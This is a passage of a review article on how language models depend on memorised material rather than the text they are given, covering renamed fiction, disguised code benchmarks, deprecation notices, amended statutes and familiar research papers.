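*MemoReason* renamed only passages on famous topics, so its results don't allow this subtraction. Two of them suggest that some of the drop may come simply from the difficulty of reading unfamiliar names such as Velanthor. The drops in the last column of the table range only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, although the models range from a small open one to Claude and one might expect models that know more to lose more. OLMo 3 7B Think also showed no clear tendency to lose more on passages whose names were common in its training data. These results don't rule out memory as the cause, because even a small model probably knows a good deal about France.

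### When a question depends on knowing the characters

The largest published effects of replacing names come from television. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) gave three models six tasks about characters in series, films and novels. They then replaced the main characters' names with names from another culture. For example, Monica from *Friends* became Bojing.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
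|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the criminal in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Choose a character's personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| Answer a question about a *Friends* scene | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

The gap between the first row and the last arises because a question about a scene can be answered with a phrase from the scene, whatever the characters' names are, while guessing the speaker can depend on knowing the characters. The model is given a few lines of dialogue without labels and has to decide which are Monica's. Someone who knows *Friends* can tell from her manner, but when she is renamed Bojing, that knowledge is harder to apply, and a short scene may contain nothing about what Bojing is like.

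Renaming therefore removes memorised lines as well as background knowledge that the model is arguably meant to have for the task. Jiang and Ferraro tried to make up for this by adding short descriptions of the characters, but the scores hardly changed. They conclude that the models had depended on remembering the scripts. The descriptions were quite thin, though ("responsible, caring, and organized"), and gave much less background than ten seasons of the show.

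They also had three people answer 100 questions with the original names and then with new ones. No one's score changed by more than three points, which suggests that the renamed questions were still answerable. But everyone had answered the original versions first and may have remembered their answers. More tellingly, the one person who knew the series got 87% right with the original names, against 46% and 61% for the other two, so familiarity helps people with these questions too.

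One of the published name lists also gives Monica a man's name and Joey a woman's. If the pronouns stayed the same, some scenes would contradict themselves, a kind of mistake the *MemoReason* rules prevent.

Jiang and Ferraro think models should use relevant background knowledge while working from the text, instead of recalling the script word for word. They call this "memorization-constrained reasoning." To encourage it, they told the models to identify speakers from relationships, events and personality, and not to retrieve the lines from memory. With the original names, this instruction lowered GPT-4o's score from about 78% to 70%, a much smaller drop than renaming caused. Telling it to rely on memory barely changed its score, which fits their view that it was already doing so. The 8-point drop doesn't measure how much GPT-4o had recited, because an instruction not to use memory could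 also make a model discard useful knowledge.

### Plots that survive renaming

A model may still recognise a story after its characters are renamed. Jiang and Ferraro tested this with 200 passages from 40 series, films and novels. The three models identified the source of 94% to 98% of the passages with the original names, 52% to 58% with ordinary names from the same culture, and 24% to 40% with names from another culture. Jiang and Ferraro did not change the minor characters' names, which probably helped the models. The plot and the style of the dialogue may have helped too.

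This could hide the effect of memory in a study that finds no drop. The main example of such a study is *STAGE* (2026), which contains 151 English and Chinese screenplays, averaging about 30,000 words, and 5,010 questions that require connecting several scenes. In the main comparison, a search program gave each model up to eight extracts from the screenplay.

| Model | Original names, with extracts | New names, with extracts | Original names, question only | New names, question only |
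|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 61.2% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6% | 60.8% | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 61.8% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8% | 61.4% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

None of the changes from renaming was distinguishable from zero. For Claude with extracts, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.5, so the test was precise enough to show that a drop as large as the 3.37 points the same model lost in *MemoReason* is unlikely.

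One reason may be that the models could recall few answers for renaming to disrupt. Without the screenplay, even the best model answered only about a fifth of the questions, as the last two columns show. A question about how a film character's aims change over five scenes is harder to answer from general knowledge than one about when the Fifth Republic began.

The renaming was also light. *STAGE* removed titles and replaced selected names, but kept dates and any real places that mattered to an answer. In its example from *August: Osage County*, Barbara and Violet Weston become Clara Ford and Vivian Weston. The surname Weston remains, and Violet's husband is still called Beverly in the model answer. A model that knew the play could easily recognise it. *STAGE* acknowledges that distinctive plots and dialogue may make a film recognisable.

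A role-playing task in *STAGE* gives weak evidence that real names do bring out some outside knowledge. Models had to speak as a character at a particular point in the film, without using anything the character hadn't learned yet. When the names were replaced, they imitated the characters slightly less well but kept slightly better to what the characters knew. Claude's score for imitation fell from 4.93 to 4.90 out of 5, while its score for keeping to the character's knowledge rose from 4.95 to 4.99. These changes are tiny, and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

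Other recent tests on scenes have found larger effects. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) uses 508 multiple-choice questions about 170 scenes to test whether models can detect hostility behind polite words. Replacing the characters' names while keeping their ranks and relationships lowered four of the five models' scores by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 points. The fifth model's score held steady, but the researchers had trained that model for the task. Whether a polite remark is hostile depends a good deal on who says it, so knowing the characters may have helped more here than in *STAGE*. The lower scores could also reflect a general difficulty with the new names.

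### Detective stories with famous names

Researchers sometimes choose familiar replacement names. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked three models from the GPT-4 family to identify the culprit in mysteries by Arthur Conan Doyle, Agatha Christie and others. Gupta swapped the characters' names with each other in one version of each story, and used names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood in other versions.

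Accuracy was highest with the original names and dropped noticeably when the characters swapped names. In the paper's detailed results, it rose again with the famous names, but according to the abstract, widely recognised substitutes were the ones that reduced accuracy. Gupta suggests that models do better with names they have often seen in training.

Another possible explanation is that swapping names within a story creates a context-memory conflict, because the remembered culprit's name is still in the text but now belongs to someone else. A model that recites "James Windibank" for "A Case of Identity" will name an innocent character. If Windibank has instead become Draco Malfoy, the remembered name appears nowhere in the story, which could lead the model to work out the culprit from the text. Counting how many wrong answers named the original culprit could separate these explanations,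 but the paper doesn't report that count.

Changing the names also does little to stop a model from using a solution it remembers. In "Silver Blaze", the dead racehorse trainer turns out to be the villain, and the horse killed him. A model that remembers this only has to find the trainer's new name. Benchmarks that rename the characters of well-known novels to prevent models from relying on memory, as ∞Bench does, have the same weakness. Their designers could measure it by giving models the renamed passages and asking which book they come from.

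## Well-known code

Renaming works better on a program than on a novel. A program runs the same way whatever its functions are called, so researchers can replace the names throughout and run the code to check that they changed nothing else. Running the code also gives them the right answer to many questions, so they don't need a judge that may have memorized the program.

A model can recite code in several ways. It can recall a public project's files, bug fixes or documentation instead of looking at the copy in its input. It can go by a function's name and ignore the code in its body, for example by assuming that a function called `sort` sorts. This doesn't require any memory of the particular program. It can also use a library, a collection of ready-made functions, as it worked when the model was trained, even though the prompt describes an update.

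### Bug fixes that models already know

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, a popular tool for building websites. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the project's code from just before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened, and AI companies widely reported their scores on it. The bug reports and the original fixes are all public.

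OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first was faulty tasks. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

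The second reason was memory, which the faulty tasks made more useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, a detail found in the release notes. A model working only from the bug report and the code would have had little chance of choosing the same name, so a test like this favours recall over reading the material provided.

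OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, over 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude quoted four lines that a fix had deleted, along with the comment above them. The examples are hand-picked, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 fixes each model could recall.

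GPT-5.2's example also shows how recall can go wrong. The original fix stops Django from searching its database when a login has no username or no password. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix exactly, and it did get the new condition word for word. But it put the condition at the top of the function, before the step that looks for the username under another label, such as "email". In the real fix that step comes first. GPT-5.2's version would refuse a login whenever a site passed the user's email address under that label. (The model did describe its version as approximate.)

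To measure how common such recall is, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a pilot study on SWE-bench Verified. Experts split each bug report into pieces and showed them to a model in rounds, from the general to the specific. The model saw the task's ID but none of the project's code. After each round, the experts looked in its answer for correct details that they had not yet revealed, and graded what they found:

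1. No recall.
2. The files or functions that the fix changed.
3. The idea behind the fix.
4. Actual lines of the fix, or details of its tests.

Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and reached the highest grade on more than 18%. The middle grades are weak evidence of recall, because a programmer who knows Django could often guess the right file from half a bug report. The pilot did not measure how often models guess correctly without recall, which it could have done by grading their guesses about brand-new bugs in the same way.

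### Familiar projects in disguise

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the models the code but disguised it. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that it still worked and still had the bug. Each model worked as an agent, able to search, read, edit and run files over many steps.

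| Model | Solved, original | Solved, names changed | Solved, full disguise | Average steps, original → full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall in the pilot, so its large drop isn't comparable with the others. Changing the names caused most of the decline in scores. Rewording the bug report made no difference to the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

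The two models whose steps the researchers analysed used over 80% of their extra steps to find the relevant code. On one Django bug with the original names, the agent searched the right folder almost immediately and finished in 37 steps. With the names disguised, it took 217 steps to reach the same fix. The agent had been using its memory to decide where to read, as an experienced Django programmer would. This is fairly harmless as long as the agent then reads the code.

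As a control, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on unfamiliar code, using 110 tasks created after its release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that memory explains the drop on the older tasks, but the control is small. The model lost about 24% of its successes on the older tasks, and the same loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps is better evidence, because the disguise raised it by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones.

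### Answering questions without the documentation

A project's documentation is to its code roughly what a study guide is to a novel, and a model may know the documentation better than the code. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten of the SWE-bench projects. They had models answer questions closed-book, with only the code after removing all comments and documentation, and with the complete project. They wrote 528 questions that could be answered from the code alone and 100 that drew on the documentation.

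GPT-5.4 marked each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the researchers combined the marks into a score from 0 to 1. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro:

| Questions | No code | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| Drawing on the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

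Access to the code raised the average by 0.36 on the first set and 0.23 on the second. The code therefore gave the models a lot of information they could not recall from memory, even for projects as famous as Django.

A third of the marks are for specificity, which means naming particular files and functions, even if they are the wrong ones. A closed-book score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of an answer was right. On the documentation questions, Claude's closed-book answers averaged 4.05 out of 5 for specificity but 3.05 for accuracy.

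The closed-book scores were higher on the documentation questions, which fits the idea that models remember text about code better than the code itself. But the researchers produced the two sets of questions in different ways, so the documentation questions may have been easier.

The most puzzling result is that models scored 0.860 on the documentation questions after the researchers removed the documentation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models worked out much of the missing information from the code. But the project's names were still in the code, so a model could recognise Django and recall its documentation. The models scored 0.629 on these questions without any code, so recall could account for a good part of the 0.860. Repeating the test with new names would help separate the two explanations.

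### Rebuilding a project from a description

A model can also recite a project when it is supposed to write a new one. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write programs from detailed descriptions of what each should do, starting with an empty folder and without internet access. Each of the 186 descriptions was based on a public project, but the models could organise their code however they liked. A task counted as solved only if the program passed every hidden test.

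To find copied code, the researchers divided each program into tokens, here small units such as names, brackets and operators. They then compared every run of 12 consecutive tokens with the original project:

overlap = runs that also occur in the original ÷ all runs in the model's code

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks with over 50% overlap | Tasks with over 75% overlap |
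|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |

The other seven models, like GPT-5.6 Sol, had no task above 50%. All the models worked from the same descriptions, so the descriptions alone can't explain an overlap of 98%. Those Claude models had almost certainly memorised parts of the projects. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model can solve most of the tasks without copying long stretches of the original.

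Copying didn't clearly help the models pass the tests, either. Ding and colleagues compared solve rates between tasks with more than 50% overlap and the other tasks. The rate on the high-overlap tasks was 0.6 points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, even a 9.6-point difference is about what chance would produce. The projects that the models remembered may also have been harder or easier than the others.

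Another reason high overlap doesn't guarantee success is that it measures how much of the model's code came from the original, not how much of the original the model reproduced. A short program copied entirely from one small part of a large project would score 100% but fail most of the tests. A model could also remember a project's design and still score low, because writing it out with different names would break up most of the matching runs.

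### Reading the name instead of the body

Smaller tests on single functions and classes show how much models rely on names in the code. In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o recognised a program as the game Minesweeper when the names were intact. Without them, it described the program line by line and never mentioned a game. Across a set of everyday programs, hiding the names lowered the score of GPT-4o's summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. For solutions to programming-competition problems, where names are often single letters anyway, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

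Names are a legitimate clue to what a program is for, so a poorer summary after renaming isn't a sign of recitation. But names shouldn't matter when a model works out what a program returns for a given input, so Le and colleagues asked models to predict the output of 96 competition programs, with the original names and with four kinds of replacement. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

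| Model | Original names | Placeholders, such as `var1` | Look-alike strings of characters | Medical terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every model did worst with the look-alike strings. If the models had simply relied on the names, they should have done worst with the misleading names. Look-alike strings are easy to mix up in any program, so at least part of the drop probably has nothing to do with memory.

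The same study also tested for recitation more directly. The researchers gave the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones, and counted how often a model still gave the published output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, where a match could easily be chance. On the competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the published output 9 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and 3 times with misleading names. GPT-4o also gave published outputs, while DeepSeek V3 never did. These are memory answers in the strict sense, and the familiar names seem to have made them more likely. The paper doesn't report the total number of predictions, so the rate can't be calculated.

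Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) looked at misleading names more closely, in a study of what they call "lexical superstition". They put the names from one function into another and asked models which of the two functions' descriptions matched the code. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, so it didn't need the names to understand the code. With the borrowed names, its accuracy fell to 76%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 93% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

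In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that measured how far numbers lie from their average. The code already calculated the average, but the researchers had renamed the function `even_odd_count`. The model wrote code to count even and odd numbers.

Misleading names probably did more harm here than in the experiment by Le and colleagues because choosing between two descriptions is easier to do from the names alone. Le and colleagues told the models to work through the program step by step, which is hard to do without reading the body. A third task supports this explanation. When Shen and colleagues asked what type of data a variable held, and the surrounding code determined the answer, changing the variable's name changed accuracy by no more than about three points.

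They also tried warning models that the names might be wrong and telling them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. This recovered part of the lost performance, but never all of it. The models in this study are old, and a current model may be less easily misled.

Models can also recognise some algorithms from the structure of the code. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked three older models to find seven common algorithms in real Java code, then replaced the names in the code with random ones. GPT-4o mini found 92% of the algorithms with the original names and 88% with the random ones. Mixtral fell from 90% to 85%, while Llama 3.1 rose from 80% to 84%. The models also raised fewer false alarms with the random names, which the researchers suggest is because they could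 no longer mistake a function for bubble sort when it was called "sort".

### A sorting function with one symbol changed

Recognising an algorithm is different from reading every line of it. Bubble sort, one of the seven algorithms in that study, repeatedly compares neighbouring items in a list and swaps any that are in the wrong order. This version has one symbol changed:

```python
def sort_ascending(items):
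    n = len(items)
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n - 1 - i):
            if items[j] < items[j + 1]:
                items[j], items[j + 1] = items[j + 1], items[j]
    return items
```

The usual version has `>` in the fifth line, so it swaps two neighbours when the left one is larger. This one swaps them when the left one is smaller. Suppose the list is [2, 3, 1]:

1. The function compares 2 with 3 and swaps them, which gives [3, 2, 1].
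2. It compares 2 with 1 and leaves them alone.
3. On the next pass it compares 3 with 2 and leaves them alone.

The function returns [3, 2, 1]. A model reciting what bubble sort normally does would output [1, 2, 3]. The most useful reply for a programmer would give the actual result and point out that the function's name implies ascending order, so the comparison is probably a mistake.

The answer [1, 2, 3] could come from the function's name or from the familiar pattern of loops and swaps. A researcher could test this by renaming the function `f` and asking again with several different lists. If the error disappears, the name probably caused it. If the error remains, the pattern probably led the model to answer as if the code used bubble sort's usual comparison.

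The edit must also change the correct answer. Replacing `>` with `>=` would make the function swap equal numbers too, but the sorted list would look the same. A model that recited the usual result would still be right, so the test would not show whether it had read the code. The renaming studies deliberately kept every program's behaviour the same, so none of them tested an edit like the one above.

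### When the prompt describes an update

Libraries change after a model's training ends, so programmers often need to tell a model about an update. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested whether three small Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, act on such updates. Each model first solved a set of short Python problems. The researchers then told it that a function or operator in its solution was deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it, and gave it the same problem again. In some prompts they named a replacement function instead. A solution that still used the old function counted as a memory answer.

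All three models mostly kept using the old code, although the two larger ones followed the notice more often than the smallest. On questions about capital cities, by contrast, larger models relied more on memory. This may be because following a notice about code takes skill, since the model has to find another way to solve the problem.

The models were least likely to stop using operators, which is understandable, since Python is very unlikely to drop its basic operators. When the prompt named a replacement, solutions were correct less often than when they only had to avoid a function, and the largest model often used both the old function and the new one.

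The scoring may exaggerate how much the models ignored the prompt. A deprecated function usually still works, so a program that uses it can be correct, even if it is poor style. An explicit instruction not to use the function would be a stricter test. These models are also far smaller than the ones most programmers now use. Jeripity Venkata's five larger models always adopted a false sentence when told to rely only on the document, so current models may follow deprecation notices much better.

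Bae and colleagues also tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether its answer would follow the prompt or its memory. They trained a simple classifier on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested it on code. The prompt and memory conflicted in every case, so the classifier was detecting which one the model followed, not whether there was a conflict. Its best accuracy was 80.65%, at one layer of the largest model, but at most layers it was close to chance (50%), and picking the best of many layers makes the result look stronger than it is. They also altered the models' internal activity to steer answers towards the prompt or towards memory. At best this improved the success rate by 12.6% over a random baseline, and the effect depended on the model's size, the task and the direction of steering.

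### What running the code can settle

Running a program shows what it does with a particular input. The altered bubble sort turns [2, 3, 1] into [3, 2, 1], even if a model confidently predicts something else. Running GPT-5.2's version of the Django fix on a login labelled "email" would also reveal its mistake.

An agent that can run code can do this check itself, and its habits may affect how much it relies on memory. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, DeepSeek used 31.4% of its extra steps to run small experiments on the code, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek's score also fell less, by 6.0 points compared with 11.2. The researchers suggest that exploring more protected DeepSeek, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that.

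A successful run doesn't show that code works on inputs nobody tried. This has been a problem for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended in February 2026, partly because models could recall less of it. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A separate review, in which AI agents did most of the checking, put this figure at 4.1%.

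Running the code also can't show whether a model worked out a fix or recalled it. SWE-bench's tests come from the same code changes as the original fixes, so a model that recites an original fix correctly will pass them. To test whether the model could have worked out the fix from the code, a researcher needs a disguised project or a bug that is newer than the model.

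## Well-known papers and laws

Unlike most novels, papers and laws change after publication. Researchers revise, correct and sometimes retract papers, and legislatures amend and repeal statutes. Much of the writing about a well-known paper or statute may describe an earlier version, so a model trained on that writing may have learned a result or rule that the current document no longer contains. Researchers had to alter novels and encyclopedia articles deliberately to create this kind of conflict, but it arises in ordinary work when a lawyer pastes in a newly amended act.

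*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text current on 1 September 2026. At least one cited section had since changed or disappeared in 50.7% of the decisions, and in 67.1% of those from the Supreme Court.

In one of these cases, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs, but an amendment added them in 2015. A model will therefore get the 2014 case wrong if it applies the current text, and it could give a sister bad advice today if it relies on its memory of the 2014 ruling.

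Legal benchmarks rarely test whether a model has used the right version of a law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded this. A model could get full marks for citing the correct section number while relying on wording that no longer applied.

### Asking whether anyone has studied a question

Researchers often ask models about the literature on a topic, and a remembered paper can affect the answer even when it isn't in the input. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zyskind took 40 questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts of each, such as the method or the outcome, until searches found no paper that answered the new version. Zyskind then gave the models a list of four papers and asked whether anyone had already studied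 the question.

Two AI models sorted the replies into "studied", "open" and "hedged". A typical hedged reply called the question open but said earlier work had answered most of it. The table gives the percentage of each kind of reply for two of the six models.

| Question and supplied papers | GPT-6 Astra: studied / hedged / open | Claude Sonnet 5.5: studied / hedged / open |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, with the paper that answers it | 100 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |
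| Original question, without that paper | 45 / 12 / 42 | 68 / 18 / 15 |
| Changed question, with the original paper | 0 / 70 / 30 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Changed question, with the original paper replaced by one on the same topic | 0 / 18 / 82 | 0 / 50 / 50 |

These two models never said outright that a changed question had been studied, but they often hedged. The six models together hedged in 61% of replies when the list included the original paper and in 33% when a related paper replaced it. However, when Zyskind asked for a plain yes or no, the models correctly said in 97% and 91% of cases that nobody had studied the question.

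The second row of the table shows the models using memory, because no paper on the list answered those questions. Zyskind also asked the models, without supplying any papers, which work answered each original question. Astra could name the paper for 26 of the 40. It classed 62% of those 26 questions as studied, compared with 14% of the rest. Memory helped here because the user wanted to know about the literature, not just the four papers on the list.

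Memory helped less with the changed questions. Replacing the original paper reduced hedging by 47 points when the model did not remember that paper, but by only 14 points when it did. Part of this gap may come from other differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Hedging fell by about 50 points for each OpenAI model but barely changed for two of the three Anthropic models, which remembered most of the papers.

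The models also exaggerated what the papers they cited had done. On 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference, they claimed 43 times that an earlier paper nearly or fully answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. Asked to check the papers separately, usually with the full text, the same models rejected 31 of the 34. They could evidently read the papers well enough, but their first answers didn't reflect a careful reading. (AI models did all the grading in this study, so some of the errors may be the graders'.)

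Memory is a bigger problem when a model has to review a paper it already knows. Zyskind gave the six models research ideas from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions and asked them to judge the ideas against the literature as it stood at the submission deadline. The models said that 58% of the ideas human reviewers had graded most novel had already been studied, compared with 28% of those graded least novel. They also seemed to recognise 72% of the top-graded ideas and 33% of the lowest-graded. The most likely explanation is that the most original ideas became well-known papers, which the models mistook for earlier work.

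### Finding papers that a model already knows

To test whether a model reads the papers it is given, a researcher can first screen out those it remembers. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) did this in *Priced Guidance* using only titles. They gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 popular AI papers published between May 2023 and August 2026, and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. They left out anything after a colon in a title, because subtitles often describe the method. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 by comparing them with summaries of the actual papers.

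The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December, so the model's knowledge of papers dropped sharply around then. For their own experiment, Wen and colleagues excluded every paper on which any of five models scored 80 or more.

The threshold is a practical choice, and a paper below it may still be partly familiar. The score also depends on how readily a model guesses. On the 87 papers that Wen and colleagues kept for their main test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5, and the other four models averaged between 13 and 27. Astra may have learned less about these papers, or it may have guessed less readily.

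*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) similarly tested whether a model could recall which papers had later been published. The model answered that it didn't know for 96% of papers when given only the title, and for 90% when also given the authors' names. Its occasional claims that a paper had been published were guesses, and it made them more often about papers that were still unpublished. A recall test therefore has to measure whether the model's answers are correct as well as how often it gives one.

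Neither check shows which figures a model would recite. A prompt in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) comes closer, because it asks for a paper's main finding, the direction of the effect, the test statistic and the sample size. A researcher could then change the figures in the paper that the model remembers and ask it to summarise the altered version.

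No published study appears to have tested whether models summarise or review the version of a well-known paper they are given, so there is little evidence on this. When *MemoReason* changed the numbers in short encyclopedia passages, models rarely gave the original figures. That is mildly reassuring, but a paper is far longer. A paper with a published correction would make a good test without any editing, provided the correction changed a result that models remember.

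### Which law applied at the time

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events took place, with some exceptions. A Chinese court that decides a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may therefore need the law that applied before the Civil Code took effect in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models get this right, using a collection of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the text of any statute, and had to name the provisions that applied. For each case,

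score = provisions named in the right version ÷ all provisions named by the model or the court

All nine models averaged above 0.70 on cases under the Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases under earlier statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% came from the opposite mistake.

Huang and colleagues then used two sets of questions to test what knowledge the models lacked. In the first set, the models identified whether a provision came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute, and they got 88% to 100% of the 50 questions right. The second set had 16 questions about the rules for when the Code applies to earlier events, and every model got more than 80% right. So the models could usually tell the versions apart and answer questions about the rules for choosing between them, but they did not apply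 those rules in actual cases.

Most of the models scored considerably higher on old-law cases when the prompt reminded them to consider the timing of events and whether laws apply retroactively, without stating any rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's score, at its high reasoning setting, rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved less, from under 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13. More reasoning without a reminder made no consistent difference.

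The first set of questions was easier than the real task, which requires the model to recall an old provision from the facts of a case, because it showed the model the provision and offered two choices. Still, a reminder that contained no legal information produced large gains, which suggests that many of the errors came from defaulting to the current law.

Models can also favour the older law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law, including ten cases that involved a 2018 amendment and related recent rulings. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, and they tended to repeat pre-amendment reasoning. Ten cases are very few, but both results would make sense if models favour whichever version is more prominent in their training data. China's Civil Code received enormous attention, while the Indian amendment followed decades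 of writing about the older rules. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Supplying the wrong version

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the facts of Thai cases together with the sections of law the court had cited, either as they stood at the time or as they stand now. Answers were scored out of 10 under the Thai bar exam's marking scheme. On cases where the law had since been amended, the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points.

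The whole loss came from 428 cases in which the rule itself had changed, where the score fell by 0.45 points. It didn't fall on the 331 cases in which only the wording had changed, which shows that the content of the supplied text caused the loss, not merely its unfamiliar phrasing. However, the models had little to recite. Without a search tool, only five of the publicly available models that the team ranked could recall any Thai law.

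Models know European Union law better. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the supplied text contradicts that law. The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Each model answered them without any text, with the two real acts, and with acts that the researchers had altered to point towards a wrong answer.

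One question is about fishing rules at the end of 1983, when a new regulation had replaced the rules on saithe but herring remained under an older one. In the altered version, the title contained the word "uniform", a new clause covered all fishing voyages, and the provisions on herring were no longer in their original place. A reader of that version could reasonably conclude that the new regulation covered both saithe and herring.

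The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct under the real law.

| Model | No text | Real acts | Altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of these models did worse than chance with the altered acts, clearly because they followed the text. Gemini changed correct answers to wrong ones on at least 56% of the questions, although the prompt allowed it to disregard a text that seemed misleading. Altering only a fifth of the passages lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 88.4% to 35.7%.

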